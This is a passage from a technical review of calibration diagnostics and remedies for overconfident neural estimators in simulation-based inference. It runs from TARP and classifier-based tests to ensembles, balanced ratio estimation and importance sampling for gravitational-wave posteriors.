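TARP brings in the data through its reference points. Lemos and colleagues prove that correct expected coverage is enough to show that an estimator is exact, under these conditions:

- Coverage is correct at every level 1 − α.
- It stays correct for every function θᵣ(x) that places the regions according to the data.
- The estimator gives positive density wherever the true posterior does, and both densities are continuous in θ.

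The proof relies mainly on the second condition. Suppose we move the reference point only for data sets close to a particular x. If the average coverage is still correct, the region's true probability for those data sets can't have changed. Since this holds wherever we move the point, the ratio of the true density to the estimated one, averaged over small regions, must be the same everywhere in parameter space. Both densities integrate to one, so they are equal.

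This argument fails if the reference points are independent of the data, because we then can't move the regions for one data set without moving them for all the others. If an estimator returns the prior, the true value and the samples are all independent draws from the prior, so each is equally likely to be the closest to any point chosen without looking at x. The fraction f of samples closer to that point than the true value is therefore uniformly distributed, and the estimator passes.

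Lemos and colleagues confirmed this with 500 simulations of a model with a N(0, 1) prior and 50 measurements, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The prior passed both the highest-density test and TARP with independent random reference points. It clearly failed TARP when they placed each reference point at the first measurement plus a random offset. When the reference points depended less on the data, the curve was closer to the diagonal.

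In the running example, we can put the reference point at x itself. The likelihood falls with the distance between θ and x, so TARP then ranks θ values in the reverse order of the likelihood. On average, only 30% of prior draws are closer to x than the true value is. With just 20 test cases, we expect the average of f to be about three standard errors below 0.5.

Lemos and colleagues report that the choice of reference points matters little except when the estimator returns the prior. The theorem about partial data implies a wider exception. Their data-dependent points used only the first of the 50 measurements, so an estimator that used that measurement and ignored the other 49 would pass, even though its posterior would be seven times too wide. With real simulators, the data often can't serve directly as a reference point because they are a different kind of quantity from the parameters,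 as with a stellar stream and a dark matter mass. A separate network's rough prediction of the parameters could serve instead, but the test would detect lost information only if that prediction uses it.

### Measuring what the estimator has learned

Hermans and colleagues recommend reporting expected information gain alongside coverage. It is the average of log p(θ | x) − log p(θ) over simulated pairs, or how much the data raise the log density of the true value. In practice, the estimator's density q replaces the unknown posterior:

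G = average of [ log q(θ | x) − log p(θ) ]

G is the prior's log score minus the estimator's, with lower scores better. It therefore ranks estimators exactly as the log score does, but it has a meaningful zero, the score of an estimator that has learned nothing. The unit is the nat, which is the unit of information when logarithms are natural. In the Gaussian example:

| Estimator | Expected coverage of its 95% region | Information gain G (nats) |
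|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior, N(x/2, 1/2) | 95% | 0.35 |
| Half the correct variance, N(x/2, 1/4) | 83% | 0.19 |
| Prior, N(0, 1) | 95% | 0 |
| Half the correct standard deviation, N(x/2, 1/8) | 67% | −0.46 |

The last estimator knows where the centre of the posterior is, yet it scores worse than the prior because it is so overconfident.

A positive gain shows that the estimator has learned something, but not how much it has missed, because the best achievable gain for a real simulator is unknown, as is the lowest achievable loss. In the model of Modrák and colleagues, 20 data points contain 3.04 nats of information about the two means. An estimator that ignores one point gains 3.00 nats, which wouldn't look suspicious to someone who didn't know the maximum.

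But if a second network reaches a clearly higher gain on the same test cases, the first must be missing some information in the data, even if its coverage is good. Hermans and colleagues found that the log density of the true parameters generally rose as they increased the number of training simulations, so the estimators trained on fewer simulations had left information unused.

### Letting a classifier find the error

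Yao and Domke (2023), in *Discriminative Calibration*, train a classifier to find the best test quantity. For each simulated pair (θ, x), they draw M samples from the estimator at the same x. The classifier takes one parameter value and x, and predicts whether the value is the true one or a sample. If the estimator is exact, the classifier can't do better than guessing.

With the two classes weighted equally, its performance on held-out simulations gives a number:

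D = average log probability of the correct label + log 2

A classifier that guesses has D = 0. The best possible classifier has an expected D equal to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the true and estimated posteriors. This divergence measures their mismatch on a scale from 0 to log 2 (about 0.69), and is zero only if they agree almost everywhere. Any weaker classifier has a lower expected D, so D is a lower bound on the mismatch.

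The best classifier gives the true value a probability of p(θ | x)/(p(θ | x) + q(θ | x)), which rises with the density ratio g. The classifier therefore learns the ideal test quantity of Modrák and colleagues from simulations, without needing the likelihood. If the estimator returns the prior, the classifier has to tell matched (θ, x) pairs from shuffled ones, which is the same task NRE uses to train its network. Yao and Domke also show that if the classifier is given only the rank of each value, the method becomes ordinary SBC and the prior passes again.

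The test for whether D is larger than expected by chance keeps the trained classifier fixed, shuffles the labels within each held-out simulation many times, and counts how often the shuffled labels score at least as well as the real ones. This test has the correct false alarm rate for any classifier and any number of simulations. In a Gaussian example with small errors in the posterior's mean or variance, it detected the errors more often than SBC with a correction for testing several parameters. In some cases SBC needed ten times as many simulations to do as well.

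Yao and Domke also applied the method to a model of how galaxies cluster, with 14 parameters and a simulator that takes about 5,000 CPU hours per run. They used 2,000 simulations to compare single normalizing flows with averages of five flows on three versions of the data. D ranged from 0.015 to 0.076 for the single flows and from 0.013 to 0.044 for the averages. Most of these values were many standard errors above zero, so the errors in the posteriors were measurable, though small. The classifier's output also showed that the estimator was underconfident about the parameter for galaxy concentration.

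How convincing a low D is depends on the quality of the classifier. If the estimator failed to extract some feature from raw data, a similar classifier may miss the same feature. Dax and colleagues argue that classifiers often detect what the estimator missed, because their task is easier than producing a whole distribution. A tester can also give the classifier quantities known to be hard to learn.

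The divergence is still an average over data sets, but its contributions are never negative, so they can't cancel as coverage errors can. The average can still be small when the error at a rare observation is large.

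## Are neural estimators overconfident in practice, and what reduces it?

Many neural estimators are overconfident, especially when trained on few simulations. The main evidence is a benchmark by Hermans and colleagues, who measured the coverage of nearly all the common methods on seven simulators and found that every method was overconfident on at least one.

### The benchmark

| Simulator | Output | What the methods had to infer |
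|---|---|---|
| SLCP, an invented test problem | Positions of four random points in a plane | Two of the five parameters behind the points' distribution |
| Weinberg | Scattering angle in a particle collision | Fermi's constant |
| M/G/1 | Five quantiles of the times between departures from a queue | Three parameters for arrivals and service |
| Lotka–Volterra | Predator and prey populations over time | The predators' parameters |
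| Spatial SIR | Snapshot of an epidemic on a grid | Infection and recovery rates |
| Gravitational waves | Signals in two detectors | Masses of two merging black holes |
| Stellar streams | Density of stars along a stream | Dark matter mass |

Hermans and colleagues tested NPE and NRE, sequential versions of NPE, NLE and NRE, and two kinds of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). ABC is an older technique that keeps the parameter values whose simulated data come closest to the real data. The simulation budget doubled at each step from 1,024 to 131,072. For NPE and NRE, they trained five networks at each budget and measured highest-density coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations, at stated levels from 5% to 95%. They used 300 observations for each non-amortized method.

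These test sizes are large enough to show serious failures. If the true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the estimated coverage is about 0.3 percentage points with 5,000 cases and 1.3 points with 300.

Overconfidence was especially prominent in sequential methods and ABC at small simulation budgets, the setting they were designed for. NPE and NRE tended to be more conservative, but neither was reliably so. Small budgets generally made overconfidence worse, but large ones didn't rule it out. Hermans and colleagues point out that accepting imperfect matches in ABC can shift the posterior's mass to the wrong place as well as widen the posterior.

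No problem in the benchmark had more than three inferred parameters. Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse behaviour with more parameters, but they didn't test this. They also assumed the simulator was correct, so the failures they found come entirely from the inference. A wrong simulator could cause others. The benchmark shows that each method can be overconfident, but not how many published analyses are.

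### Why the posteriors come out too narrow

*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of neural estimators' overconfidence to overfitting, in which the network concentrates probability density around its training pairs.

A variation on the Gaussian example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the simulator outputs x together with 49 numbers of pure noise. The estimator returns a normal distribution whose centre is a weighted sum of all 50 numbers and whose variance is constant, and it learns the weights and the variance by minimising the NPE loss. With unlimited simulations it would find the exact posterior, N(x/2, 1/2). With a finite number, it partly fits the noise:

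| Training | Variance the estimator states | Mean squared error of its centre on new data | Expected coverage of its 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 simulations | 0.25 | 1.01 | 67% |
| 100 simulations, correct variance supplied | 0.50 | 1.01 | 83% |
| 1,000 simulations | 0.48 | 0.53 | 94% |

Coverage in the first row is too low for two reasons. The estimator learns its variance from the training set, where its centres are more accurate than on new simulations, so the variance is half what it should be. It also ignores the uncertainty in its learned weights, which is large with only 100 simulations. Correcting the variance removes only the first error, so coverage in the second row is still well below 95%.

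*Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) focuses on uncertainty about the network's weights. When simulations are scarce, many networks fit the training set equally well but give different predictions on new data. Ordinary training produces just one of these networks and doesn't account for how much their predictions vary.

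Sequential methods, which use the current posterior estimate to choose each round's simulations, may be overconfident for an additional reason. If an early estimate wrongly excludes some parameter values, later rounds run few or no simulations there, so the network gets little or no training data that could correct the error. Hermans and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation but didn't test it separately.

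### Should estimators err on the wide side?

Hermans and colleagues, like Delaunoy, consider overconfidence worse than underconfidence. They argue that posterior approximations should be too wide rather than too narrow at any simulation budget.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger of overconfidence with an example from dark matter research. High values of a particle's thermal relic mass correspond to cold dark matter, and low values to warm or hot dark matter. An overconfident posterior concentrated on high values could wrongly rule out the sterile neutrino, a well-studied candidate for warm dark matter.

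But a posterior that is too wide loses information. For many problems, the posterior's standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements. A posterior that is 41% too wide is then only as informative as an exact posterior from half the data, so the astronomers have in effect wasted half of their telescope time. They also take longer to rule out wrong theories.

An estimator that is conservative on average can still have low coverage for some observations. In the Gaussian example, the prior counts as conservative, but its coverage at x = 4 is 48%. The argument for conservative errors therefore supports widening posteriors where the network is uncertain, and by no more than necessary.

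### Averaging over several networks

The simplest remedy is an ensemble. Hermans and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting points on the same simulations and averaged their posterior densities. The variance of the averaged posterior is the average of the networks' variances plus the variance of their means, so the posterior is wider where the networks disagree. For example, if each network's posterior has a variance of 1/4 and the variance of their means is also 1/4, the ensemble's variance is 1/2.

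Ensembles consistently had higher expected coverage than their average member, and in tests with NRE on SLCP, larger ensembles had even higher coverage. Some ensembles were still overconfident. Bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the simulations, didn't always help. Hermans and colleagues suspect this is because each member effectively learns from fewer simulations. A standard bootstrap resample contains only about 63% of the distinct originals.

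A Bayesian neural network extends the same idea by starting with a prior distribution over the network's weights, updating it on the simulations, and averaging the posteriors of many networks drawn from the result. The prior matters a lot when there are few simulations, because training is then unlikely to correct any miscalibration the prior introduces. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues show that the usual prior, independent normal distributions for all the weights, gives a miscalibrated average before any training.

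They therefore designed the prior in terms of what the networks output:

1. Define a random family of functions of θ and x (a Gaussian process) whose average is the simulator's prior p(θ).
2. Adjust the distribution over weights until the networks' outputs resemble draws from this family.
3. Train on the simulations as usual.

Before training, the average network returns roughly the prior p(θ), so its expected coverage is nearly perfect. Training on simulations then moves its output gradually towards the posterior. On the benchmarks, this gave conservative posteriors with as few as about ten simulations. With so few simulations, the output is still close to the prior, so this result mainly shows that the estimator's uncertainty reflects how little it has learned.

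The Bayesian networks needed more simulations than ordinary NPE to reach the same log score, and every prediction requires running many networks. Delaunoy and colleagues could speed up learning by reducing the weight of the prior to 1% during training (a "temperature" of 0.01), but the posteriors were then sometimes overconfident.

The method was tested on simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe, each of which took about 800 CPU hours. There were 1,800 simulations for training and 200 for testing, and useful posteriors required the lower temperature. A single network could be overconfident when trained on little data, whereas the Bayesian network was conservative and had a better log score. A few hundred simulations were enough to produce calibrated and informative posteriors.

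### Balancing the classifier

Balanced neural ratio estimation, which Delaunoy and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes how NRE trains its classifier f(θ, x). Recall that f estimates the probability that a pair is matched and not shuffled. A classifier is balanced if

(average of f over matched pairs) + (average of f over shuffled pairs) = 1

The exact classifier f* satisfies the balance condition, so requiring balance doesn't exclude it. The left side of the condition is the integral of f* × (p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)). Since f* = p(θ, x) / (p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x)), this reduces to the integral of p(θ, x), which is 1.

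To see why it might prevent overconfidence, note that for any balanced f, the product of f and p(θ, x) + p(θ)p(x) integrates to one and so is itself a probability density. Its KL divergence from p(θ, x) can't be negative, which leads to

average of f*/f over matched pairs ≥ 1

For both matched and shuffled pairs, a balanced classifier tends to give the correct label a lower probability than the exact classifier does. This pushes the posterior towards the prior.

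The inequalities hold only on average, and an overconfident classifier can satisfy them. Suppose two theories are equally likely in advance, and the data are a single reading that points to the right theory 75% of the time. The exact classifier outputs 0.60 when theory and reading agree and 0.33 when they don't. A classifier that outputs 0.65 and 0.25 is also balanced, but after normalisation it gives the theory that the reading favours a probability of 85% instead of the correct 75%. Any protection against overconfidence must therefore come partly from how training behaves.

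In practice, Delaunoy and colleagues add a penalty to the NRE loss:

λ × (average f over matched pairs + average f over shuffled pairs − 1)²

With λ = 100, balanced NRE was conservative on every benchmark tested at every budget from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations, while ordinary NRE was often overconfident at small budgets. The results are averages over five networks and use 10,000 test cases. Balanced NRE had a somewhat worse log score, but the gap closed as the budget grew.

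λ has to be chosen carefully. On the Weinberg problem with 1,024 simulations, the estimator became conservative at λ of about 25. When λ was about 1,000 or more, its posteriors collapsed to the prior, because a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly balanced. Delaunoy and colleagues recommend starting with a small λ and raising it until the estimator is conservative.

### Penalizing poor coverage during training

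Balancing affects coverage indirectly. Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability*, put the coverage error itself into the loss. For each of the N simulations in a training batch, they estimate a, the probability that the network gives to parameter values with lower density than the true one. If highest-density coverage is correct, a is uniform between 0 and 1. They sort the N values from smallest to largest and add λ times this penalty to the usual loss:

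R = (1/N) Σ (i/N − aᵢ)²

In the conservative version, only gaps on the overconfident side count.

Calculating a involves counting how many sampled densities fall below a threshold. This count changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and can't be used to train the network. Falkiewicz and colleagues compute the loss with the true count but use the slope of a ramp when updating the weights. They also draw the comparison values from the prior and reweight them, which lets the method work for NRE, where sampling from the posterior would require MCMC.

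Falkiewicz and colleagues tested the conservative version on six of the earlier benchmarks, with λ = 5 and 16 comparison values. Penalized NRE was conservative everywhere except on SLCP with 1,024 simulations, and usually had a better log score than balanced NRE. Penalized NPE was not conservative on gravitational waves at any simulation budget. They say that a larger λ would fix both failures. The version that aims for exact calibration worked on only some of the problems. The penalty roughly doubled training time on a graphics processor.

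A zero penalty, computed with unlimited samples, does guarantee correct expected coverage, but many wrong estimators also reach zero. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, describe a whole family of them for Gaussian problems. In the running example, it consists of the estimators

N(wx, 1/2 + 2(1/2 − w)²)

for any number w. Setting w = 1/2 gives the exact posterior and w = 0 gives the prior. Even w = −1/2, whose centre moves in the wrong direction as x changes, has perfect highest-density coverage because its variance of 5/2 makes up for the mistake. The ordinary loss has to steer training away from these solutions, and good coverage in a later test is weaker evidence of accuracy when the network has trained on coverage.

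Remy and colleagues replace highest-density regions with balls around reference points, as in TARP. At each training step they use several rules for placing the points. A typical rule splits the data sets into two groups and shifts the reference points differently in each. They compute a coverage error for each rule and average the squared errors, so errors of opposite sign can't cancel between rules. They prove that with a rich enough collection of rules, the resulting loss is zero only if the estimator matches the true posterior for almost all data. This assumes that the true and estimated posteriors have continuous, positive densities, and that training can reach zero loss.

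The method needs only samples, so it also works for diffusion models. On SBI benchmarks, it matched a density-based penalty. On three imaging problems (wave scattering, MRI and fluid flow), it was the only added loss tested that brought the posteriors' coverage score within the range expected of a calibrated model on all three. None of the methods had trained on that score.

### How the remedies compare on new tests

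Laplante and colleagues retested balanced and coverage-penalized NPE in 2026 on four standard problems: SLCP, Lotka–Volterra, Two Moons and Inverse Kinematics. Ordinary NPE was overconfident on SLCP and Lotka–Volterra, even at the larger simulation budgets, and close to calibrated on average on the other two. Balanced NPE was overconfident on Lotka–Volterra and Inverse Kinematics at small budgets, so balancing did not prevent overconfidence in NPE as reliably as it had in NRE. With many simulations, its posteriors were too wide on Inverse Kinematics and Two Moons. The coverage penalty gave conservative posteriors in almost all cases except on SLCP, and some training runs failed numerically.

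Their own remedy targets overfitting directly. It minimises the worst average loss over all distributions of simulated pairs within a certain distance of the training set. In its practical form, the loss is

L + ε × √( average of ‖∇ log q(θᵢ | xᵢ)‖² )

where L is the NPE loss and ∇ is the gradient with respect to both the parameters and the data. The second term is large when the density changes steeply around the training pairs, as it does when a network has memorised them. This method had the best log scores overall and was conservative or close to calibrated in nearly every case. The exception was Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations, where it stayed slightly overconfident.

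The differences were larger in a cosmology test with two parameters and only 900 training simulations. Ordinary NPE was severely overconfident, balanced NPE was strongly overconfident, and coverage-penalized NPE still had coverage below every stated level. The new method's coverage was closest to the stated levels. With only 100 test simulations, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 5 percentage points at the 50% level. In the four-problem comparison, Laplante and colleagues turned off early stopping, a common safeguard that ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. Ordinary NPE would probably have done better with early stopping.

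| Remedy | What its developers proved | Where overconfidence remained |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | Nothing about coverage | Some of the seven original benchmarks |
| Bayesian neural networks | Correct expected coverage before training, for the ideal prior | Some benchmarks at low temperature |
| Balancing | Two inequalities that hold on average | Small budgets and cosmology, for NPE |
| Highest-density coverage penalty | Correct expected coverage if the penalty is exactly zero | SLCP, gravitational waves and cosmology |
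| Penalty with reference points | Exact posterior if the loss is exactly zero | None detected on the three imaging problems |
| Worst-case loss | A bound on the loss for new data, if ε is large enough | Lotka–Volterra with 1,024 simulations |

None of these proofs guarantees coverage for a network trained on a finite number of simulations. The bound for the worst-case loss comes closest to doing so, but Laplante and colleagues found the values of ε they could compute from theory far too conservative, so they chose ε by its performance on held-out simulations. Conformal prediction, which resizes a trained estimator's regions using held-out cases, does guarantee average coverage.

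Hermans and colleagues also suggest a correction that doesn't require a new network, which is to use whichever stated level has the desired coverage. For the toy estimator with half the correct standard deviation, the region labelled 99.99% has 95% coverage.

### Newer kinds of estimator

Much of the early evidence concerns classifiers and normalizing flows. Many researchers now use diffusion models or flow matching, which trains a network to give the velocities that carry random noise to posterior samples. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents software for both, notes that flow matching tends to spread probability over the whole true posterior, though this is only an observed tendency. Diffusion models trained with a particular weighting have a formal bound that discourages them from missing parts of the posterior. But an estimator can give some probability to every plausible value and still make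 its 95% regions too small.

Remy and colleagues describe diffusion models as often overconfident, and their imaging experiments support this. Two added losses that reward accurate probability statements improved their models' coverage, but the posteriors were still too narrow on most problems. Both losses are proper scoring rules or sums of them, but this doesn't ensure that training on a finite set of examples reaches the true distribution.

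Another recent approach avoids training for each simulator. TabPFN is a network pretrained on a wide variety of synthetic tables, and it makes predictions for a new table from the examples in it. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) shows how to use it for posterior estimation, with simulations as the examples. This saves many simulations, but the method inherits TabPFN's limitations. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) explains that TabPFN's calibration holds only for tasks whose structure its pretraining data capture. A scientific simulator may not be such a task, so users still need to measure coverage on their own problem.

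Ordinary applications also show overconfidence, though it is milder. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), an NPE network trained on 5,000 simulations of a damped oscillator had coverage slightly below the stated level for all three parameters, over 200 test cases. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026) describes SBI models as generally susceptible to overconfidence and uses SBC both to diagnose its networks and to correct the posteriors after training.

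Good coverage at one data size also may not hold at another. Sun, Fang and Nicholls (2026), in *Sample-Size Extrapolation in Simulation-Based Inference via Statistical Scaling*, note that calibration studies evaluate estimators at fixed numbers of observations, although a network can often accept more observations than it was trained on. The true posterior narrows as data accumulate, so an error in the estimated centre that is harmless with few observations becomes serious with many. For example, if the centre is off by half a standard deviation with 20 observations, 95% intervals have 92% coverage. If the same absolute error persists with 100 observations, it equals 1.1 standard deviations, and coverage drops to 80% even if the width is exactly right.

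Sun and colleagues reduce this error by building the expected rate of narrowing into the estimator and anchoring its centre to a conventional statistical estimate. They trained on data sets of 5 to 20 observations and tested on sets of up to 100. On all six main benchmarks, the anchored estimators agreed best with the reference posteriors at the larger sizes. The approach depends on the right rate of narrowing and an accurate anchor.

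## Can the posterior for one particular observation be checked?

An astronomer who has observed one stellar stream needs to know whether the posterior for that stream is right. The tests described so far average over many simulated streams, so they can't show this. Checking it directly would require drawing many dark matter masses from the true posterior p(θ | x₀), where x₀ is the observed stream, and counting how many fall inside the network's 95% region. The astronomer uses the network because those draws aren't available.

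Checking the posterior for one observation is difficult because simulators run only from parameters to data. A tester can fix θ and simulate as many data sets as needed, which makes coverage at a fixed true value measurable, but can't fix x₀ and collect the parameter values that produce it. When the data are continuous, no simulation will match x₀ exactly, as Deistler and colleagues point out, and near matches are common only for simple data. In the Gaussian example, about 2% of simulations land within 0.1 of x = 2. If the data were ten independent numbers that each matched this often, only about one simulation in 10¹⁷ would match on all ten.

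### Predicting coverage from the data

Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms*, estimate coverage at x₀ from simulations with similar data. Their local coverage test uses u, the posterior quantile of the true value. For a single parameter, they prove that the network's posterior at x₀ is exact if and only if u is uniform at x₀. The test runs as follows:

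1. Simulate n fresh pairs (θᵢ, xᵢ) and compute uᵢ for each.
2. For each level α on a grid between 0 and 1, train a regression model to predict from xᵢ whether uᵢ < α. Its output at x₀, r(α), estimates the probability that u < α there.
3. Compute T, the average of (r(α) − α)² over the grid.
4. Replace every uᵢ with a uniform random number, retrain the regressions and recompute T. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these values of T that exceed the real one.

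In the Gaussian example, if the estimator always returns the prior, the true value falls in the lower half of the estimated distribution 8% of the time when x = 2 and 92% of the time when x = −2. SBC averages these rates to 50%, whereas the regression estimates the rate at each x.

Zhao and colleagues tried the method on a model that ignored one of two relevant inputs. The model passed the usual histogram test on 200 cases, but a version of the new test that averages T over all cases rejected it (p = 0.004). In another experiment, a network inferred the orientation of galaxies from 20 × 20-pixel images. It had the lowest loss of several candidates on 1,000 held-out images, but local tests showed that it was severely biased for elongated galaxies. It was mostly accurate for the rounder ones, which made up 90% of the simulations.

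With several parameters, a tester can check each parameter separately or check the coverage of highest-density regions. But that coverage can be correct at x₀ even when the posterior there is wrong.

### Evaluating a classifier at the observation

Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, start from the classifier two-sample test (C2ST), in which a classifier tries to tell the network's samples from true posterior samples at x₀. Because it needs true samples, C2ST works only on benchmark problems. The local version, L-C2ST, needs only simulated pairs. It trains the same kind of classifier as Yao and Domke's method but evaluates it at x₀ alone:

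1. Train the classifier on fresh simulations to tell true values from the network's draws. Its output d(θ, x) is the estimated probability that θ is the true value.
2. Draw many values from q(θ | x₀) and average (d(θ, x₀) − ½)² over them.
3. Shuffle the labels, retrain and recompute the average many times to see how large it gets by chance.

The best possible classifier outputs d = p/(p + q), where p is the true posterior density and q is the network's estimate. If the estimate at x₀ is exact, d is 0.5 for every parameter value. For the toy estimator with half the correct variance, d is 0.41 at the posterior's centre and 0.66 at a distance of 1 from it. The network gives too much probability to values where d is below 0.5 and too little to values where d is above 0.5, so plotting d over the parameter space also shows how the estimate is wrong.

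A variant for normalizing flows runs the flow backwards. If the flow is exact, this turns the true values into standard Gaussian noise for every x, and the classifier tests for departures from that Gaussian. In this variant, the classifiers for step 3 don't depend on the flow, so a tester can train them once and reuse them for other estimators of the same problem.

Linhart and colleagues tested NPE networks trained on only 1,000 simulations. On the Two Moons problem, the flow variant needed 2,000 further simulations to detect the errors every time. On a ten-parameter problem, L-C2ST needed about 5,000. On SLCP, computing the statistic once from 5,000 simulations took 2 to 7 seconds. A highest-density version of the local coverage test took about 280 seconds there and never reached full detection.

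They also checked a model of brain signals with four parameters, using 50,000 simulations for training and 10,000 for testing. SBC on the individual parameters detected no error. Highest-density coverage showed an error on average, but not for which observations it occurred. L-C2ST, applied to nine observations, showed that the posterior got worse as the gain parameter moved from zero towards either edge of its prior.

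### What a second learned model can miss

Both tests replace the missing posterior samples with another learned model. As with Yao and Domke's classifier, a poor model makes the tests miss errors but does not cause more false alarms. Zhao and colleagues found that their test's ability to detect errors depends on the regression's accuracy, so they choose the regression with the smallest error on held-out simulations. Linhart and colleagues recommend checking the classifier's accuracy and calibration.

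In their benchmark on SLCP, C2ST with true posterior samples rejected the NPE networks at least 90% of the time, even those trained on 100,000 simulations. L-C2ST rejected them less often as the training budget grew. Across 100 observations, its scores for networks trained on 10,000 or more simulations had no significant correlation with the C2ST scores. Passing L-C2ST was therefore not good evidence that these networks' posteriors were accurate.

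Unusual observations are harder to check because few simulations resemble them. Of 10,000 simulations in the Gaussian example, about 560 land within 0.1 of x = 0 but only about 10 land within 0.1 of x = 4. Near x = 4, the second model must therefore rely on simulations farther away, where coverage may differ. Relying on them works only if coverage changes smoothly with the data. Without an assumption of this kind, no method can usefully guarantee coverage at every observation.

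### Using the posterior as the new prior

Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, avoid the second model by running SBC only on parameter values that are plausible given the observation:

1. Draw θ′ from the network's posterior for x₀.
2. Simulate new data x′ from θ′.
3. Give the network x₀ and x′ together, and draw M samples from its posterior for the combined data.
4. Rank θ′ among these samples, repeat, and check the ranks as in ordinary SBC.

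The check is justified because the posterior after one observation serves as the prior for the next. If the network is exact, θ′ comes from p(θ | x₀), and once x′ is known, θ′ is a draw from p(θ | x₀, x′), just like the M samples. For x₀ = 2 in the Gaussian example, θ′ comes from N(1, 1/2) and the combined posterior is N((2 + x′)/3, 1/3).

Step 3 must include x₀. Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, show that in this same Gaussian model even exact posteriors fail the check if the second posterior uses x′ alone. By their formula, for x₀ = 2 about 79% of the θ′ values land in the upper half of the samples, because the second posterior is pulled towards zero again. They also point out that including x₀ has a drawback, because the test then checks a different quantity from the original posterior.

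In the first of three case studies, Säilynoja and colleagues compared two mathematically equivalent forms of a hierarchical model with 50 groups. Ordinary SBC with 500 repetitions showed no problem with either form. Posterior SBC showed that each form had calibration problems on a different one of two data sets, where the other form did better. In the second study, which used historical records of hare and lynx pelts, ordinary SBC suggested a problem, but it came from parameter values that the records rule out. Posterior SBC showed good calibration and was also faster, taking 2.5 hours for 500 repetitions, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250.

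The third study, the most relevant to SBI, used amortized networks for two models that combine decision-making with brain recordings. Both networks passed ordinary SBC, at the size of the real data sets and at twice that size. On two real data sets, posterior SBC found at most minor problems with the first network, but the second network was severely miscalibrated for one parameter, the average time taken to encode a visual stimulus. With an amortized network, posterior SBC takes only seconds.

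The network must accept the combined data, which are usually twice as large as the original. If that is too large, a tester can use part of the real data in step 1. Säilynoja and colleagues describe a pass as necessary but not sufficient, and consider it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent as data are added. But some networks with simple errors do pass. If the ranks use only the parameters, a network that always returns the prior will pass. So will a network trained with the wrong prior but otherwise exact, because it updates that prior correctly. In the Gaussian example, a prior variance of 4 instead of 1 gives N(1.6, 0.8) at x₀ = 2 instead of N(1, 0.5). Posterior SBC can't detect this error with any test quantity, but ordinary SBC with draws from the correct prior would.

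### Reweighting with a known likelihood

A much stronger check is possible when one can compute the likelihood. In gravitational-wave astronomy, physicists can calculate the signal for any set of parameters and usually treat the detector noise as Gaussian, which gives p(x₀ | θ) directly. They use neural networks for speed. Importance sampling then corrects the network's posterior by giving each of its n draws a weight:

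wᵢ = p(x₀ | θᵢ) p(θᵢ) / q(θᵢ | x₀)

Draws from regions where the network puts too much probability get low weights, and the average weight estimates the evidence p(x₀). If the network is exact, all the weights are equal. Otherwise, the weighted draws are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The sample efficiency, ε = n_eff/n, measures how well the network did on this one observation.

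An estimated posterior that is too narrow does more harm than one that is too wide, as *Fast and accurate parameter estimation of high-redshift sources with the Einstein Telescope* (2025) also notes. For the toy estimator with twice the correct standard deviation, the efficiency is 66%. With half the correct standard deviation, it is typically around 30% for 1,000 draws and 5% for 100,000, and it keeps falling towards zero as draws are added, because rare draws from the tails get very large weights. A tester should therefore check whether the results stabilize as the number of draws grows.

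*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax, Green and colleagues, 2022) applied this to 42 black-hole mergers, with 100,000 draws per event and two signal models. The table also includes three simulated signals for LISA, a planned space-based detector, from *Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (2026).

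| Data | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|
| 42 mergers, faster signal model (median) | 10.9% |
| 42 mergers, slower signal model (median) | 4.4% |
| GW150914, faster model | 28.8% |
| GW200129, faster and slower model | 0.1% and 0.4% |
| Detector glitch with no signal | about 0.001% |
| Artificial data built to mislead the network | 0.006% |
| LISA, signal-to-noise ratio about 87 | 50% |
| LISA, signal-to-noise ratio about 500 | 12% |
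| LISA, signal-to-noise ratio about 1,000 | 0.05% |

The correction can be large. For the merger GW151012, the network's posterior for one combination of the masses differed clearly from that of a conventional sampler, and reweighting made the difference negligible. The whole analysis usually took under an hour with the faster signal model and about ten hours with the slower one, for which conventional methods would have needed months per event.

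Low efficiency has several possible causes. The recording of GW200129 contains a glitch, and both signal models may describe the event poorly. An error in an unimportant parameter can also lower the efficiency. Dax and colleagues found that their network often returned the prior for the phase of the wave, which hardly affected the other parameters but greatly reduced the efficiency. They now calculate the phase from the likelihood. A simpler network had an efficiency of only 1.5% on GW150914, yet its reweighted posterior was accurate.

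The corrected posterior is reliable only if there are enough effective samples. *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers* (2025) sets a target of 5,000, which takes 50,000 draws at an efficiency of 10%. For the loudest LISA signal, 20,000 draws yielded only about 10 effective samples, so random fluctuations dominated the result. Loud signals have narrow posteriors, which are harder for a network to match. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (2024) reports the same trend.

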